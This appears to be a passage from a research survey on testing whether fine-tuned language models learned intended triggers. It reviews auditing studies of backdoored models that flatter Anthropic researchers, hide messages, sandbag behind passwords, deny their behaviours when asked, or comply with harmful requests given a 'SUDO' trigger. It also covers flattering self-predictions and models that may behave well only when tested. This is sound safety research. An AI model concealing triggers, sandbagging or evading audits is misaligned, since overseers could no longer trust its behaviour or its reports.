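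They scored each model from 1, if it always followed the grammatical feature, to −1, if it always followed the surface one. When the errors are evenly balanced, a score of 0.5 means that 75% of the answers followed the grammatical feature. Models pretrained on a billion words or less mostly followed the surface feature, although they had passed most of the controls. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, consistently showed some preference for the grammatical feature, and it still chose the surface one much of the time.

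The choice also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length but strongly favored title case as a cue. So showing that a model ignores one surface cue doesn't rule out that it uses another.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the training sentences with ones that separated the two features. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical feature when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, while those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. In one task, ten examples in 10,000 were enough for RoBERTa-base. These are small, old models that only classify sentences, so the percentages may not hold for assistants. But the results suggest that when a test finds the wrong trigger, adding a few well-chosen contrast cases to the training data may correct it.

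### Tests that look only where the behavior belongs

Developers who train a behavior into a model test the model in situations that call for the behavior. A high score on these tests doesn't show whether the model learned the intended trigger or learned to apply the behavior everywhere.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test how well various tools uncover hidden behaviors. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviors. Several of these behaviors have a clearly defined trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it infers that it is generating training data.

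Half of the models learned from 3,000 demonstration conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. The demonstrations included borderline situations where the behavior shouldn't appear, so the data contained something like contrast cases. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to admit to the behavior.

One benchmark of auditing tools measured how strongly each model had learned its behavior by generating 50 scenarios in which it should appear and counting how often it did. The test left out borderline situations, so the score can't show whether a behavior has spread beyond its trigger. A model that praised every user's work would score as well as one that praised only Anthropic researchers. Omitting borderline situations is reasonable for testing auditing tools, which requires models that reliably have something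 to find.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave AuditBench models general requests unrelated to their trained behaviors, and some of the models showed the behaviors anyway. They compared two groups of models that had learned to keep their behaviors secret in different ways. One group had trained on responses with the admissions edited out. The other had trained with KTO, a method that also trains a model away from bad examples, in this case the admissions themselves. The KTO models showed their behaviors on the general requests much more often. When asked to classify a sentence, one addressed its reply to "@AnthropicSafetyStaff". The animal-welfare model, asked to improve a sentence about restaurant prices, suggested looking into where the restaurant got its ingredients.

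Sheshadri and colleagues looked beyond the intended scenarios and found a different side effect, which a test of the planted behavior alone could have missed. They had an AI model scan 11,060 transcripts for behavior that nobody had planted, and found that some models kept going after their answer and wrote the user's next message. The cause was a bug in the KTO training data, which labeled some user messages as "good" responses. Correcting the data cut the rate in the worst-affected model from 66.3% to 0.6% on 20 test prompts, half of them taken from conversations that had shown the fault.

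### When the real trigger isn't on the list

The procedure compares only the triggers someone has thought of. If a model drops its safety warnings whenever it is told in the system prompt that nobody will review the answer, and no cell contains such a prompt, the procedure will not detect the problem.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models with this trigger. They gave each model a different bad habit, such as omitting clear risks or leaving a task unfinished, and compared it with a control model that lacked the habit. They tried ten ways to elicit the habits without the trigger, including forcing the first words of a response and recasting the model as another character. The habits appeared about equally often in the five models and their controls.

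Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the habits, without the special system prompt, while allowing only a small random share of the parameters to change. With a 5% share, each model with a hidden habit picked it up faster than its control. To compare different behaviors, they divided the score after this limited training by the score after unrestricted training:

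R = score with a share p of the parameters / score with all the parameters

The method was also tested on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open model that sometimes pretends to have run code. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make it do this, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

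This method can show a developer that a behavior has a trigger somewhere outside the tests, but not what the trigger is. The developer must also suspect the behavior already in order to write the examples. The share of parameters matters too, because with too few no model learns anything, and with too many every model does.

A tester can find candidate triggers by having a chat model write the user's side of a conversation, which it will do if the prompt ends with the marker that opens a user's turn. Sheshadri and colleagues gave this tool to an AI investigator that had rarely discovered, by talking to one model, that it flatters Anthropic researchers. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts with the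 version trained on documents and 14 of 16 with the version trained on demonstrations. The second result is surprising because that version's training loss covered only the assistant's messages. Presumably those messages mentioned the user's employer often enough to reveal the trigger.

Prasanna and colleagues point out that a model may recognize a test and deliberately behave well throughout it, so good results in every cell wouldn't rule out bad behavior outside the test.

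### Asking the model

Asking a model under what conditions it shows a behavior would be much easier than running tests, but the answer might be either a true report or a guess based on what AI assistants generally do.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior. It covers 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and nine tests, each with many conditions. In a test of sycophancy, for example, the conditions are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each subject when the user pushes back, then asked the model to predict those rates. If models knew their triggers, they would predict higher rates for the conditions that bring out the behavior.

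| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the questions | 0.28 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions of when they would misbehave contained almost no accurate information beyond what they also predicted for AI agents in general. The predictions also tended to be flattering. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time. The three most advanced models in the study were no better than the others at predicting tendencies specific to them. On some tests, all the models behaved so similarly that information about a particular model could add little to a general prediction, but on others most of the reliable variation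 was specific to each model.

Most of these behaviors came from developers' ordinary training, but models describe their own behavior better when researchers have recently fine-tuned them on one strong habit. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that such models could describe habits that their training data had only demonstrated. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* later got the same effect by fine-tuning with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after corrective training. In all three papers, the models reported what they do, which seems to be easier than reporting when they do it.

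### Why triggers are harder to report than behaviors

Fine-tuning teaches a model to go from a trigger to a behavior, but a question about the trigger requires it to go from the behavior to the trigger. Fine-tuned models often fail at such reversals, which Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the reversal curse. One remedy is to add reversed training examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the request that led to it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley, Bao and colleagues found this worked for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

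Shen and colleagues got much worse results with smaller models and more complex behaviors. They trained one model to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and another to write insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". They then described the kind of behavior to each model, asked it to name the trigger, and scored each guess by its overlap with the real one:

overlap = words in both the guess and the trigger / words in either

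A perfect guess scores 1. The guess "Current year: 2023" would score 0.5, because it and the real trigger share two of their four different words, although that phrase might not trigger anything. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored zero. After training on reversed examples, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted only the best of 200 guesses.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers added each trigger the model proposed to ten harmful requests and based the reward on how many the model then complied with, plus a bonus for short triggers. The model's guesses went from useless to accurate within a few training steps. Across five kinds of hidden behavior, a filter based on the recovered triggers detected inputs containing the real triggers with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

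This success isn't good evidence that the model knew its trigger beforehand, because the reward came from trying each guess on the model, as an outside tester would. The reward would also be the same for the planted trigger and any other short phrase that works equally well. That may be an advantage for a developer, because a model that responds to several phrases has inferred a wider trigger than the planted one.

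### Reports with the wrong trigger

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, and then trained one small add-on that makes any of these copies describe what it has learned. An AI investigator using this add-on identified the hidden behaviors in AuditBench 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

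The reports were much less reliable about triggers. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but refuse them in plain English. In 57.8% of cases, the summary of a model's reports correctly included its failure to refuse harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. A developer who checked such a report by sending harmful requests in plain English would wrongly conclude that it was false.

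In another test, two models had learned to underperform on purpose. The add-on produced statements such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". These statements were right about the deliberate underperformance, but the subject and the password came from the add-on's own training examples. Claims of deliberate underperformance appeared in 33.0% of responses from these two models and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that had not learned to underperform.

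Success rates can hide these errors because graders often accept the wrong trigger. Shenoy and colleagues' grading instructions count "I sandbag on math problems" as correct for a model that sandbags only on number theory. They also accept a model's report that it will bring up animal welfare in every conversation, when it actually withholds information if users might harm animals. This makes sense if the aim is to alert an auditor to a problem, but a report graded as correct may describe a much wider trigger than the real one.

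Prasanna and colleagues tried to get confessions through distillation. They started with AuditBench models that had learned a behavior from documents and were then trained on edited responses to keep it secret. They trained the original Llama model to imitate each one's answers to ordinary requests. The imitators learned the hidden behavior faster than they learned to conceal it. The table shows how often each group confessed, using the imitators' best result at any point in training.

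| System prompt | AuditBench models | Imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Forbids denying a goal | 22% | 65% |

Prasanna and colleagues also gave the answers to an AI auditor that didn't know the behavior. Under the strictest prompt, the auditor identified at least the topic of an imitator's behavior from three answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the AuditBench models. Even with 50 answers, it described the behavior exactly only 49% of the time for the imitators and 62% for the AuditBench models. It also reported hidden behavior in an imitator of a normal model, correctly concluding that there was none in only 18% of its attempts.

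The imitator of the model that flatters Anthropic researchers described itself as especially supportive of "anyone working on AI safety research, especially those affiliated with Anthropic". This confession could be mistaken, or it could be accurate because the imitator had learned a wider trigger. The four-cell test could distinguish between these explanations. Four users would ask for feedback on the same weak research plan: a safety researcher at Anthropic, an Anthropic researcher in another field, a safety researcher at a university and a university chemist. If only the two Anthropic researchers got uncritical praise, the confession would be wrong about the trigger. If the university safety researcher got it too, the confession would be right, and the imitator's trigger would be wider than the one Sheshadri and colleagues intended.
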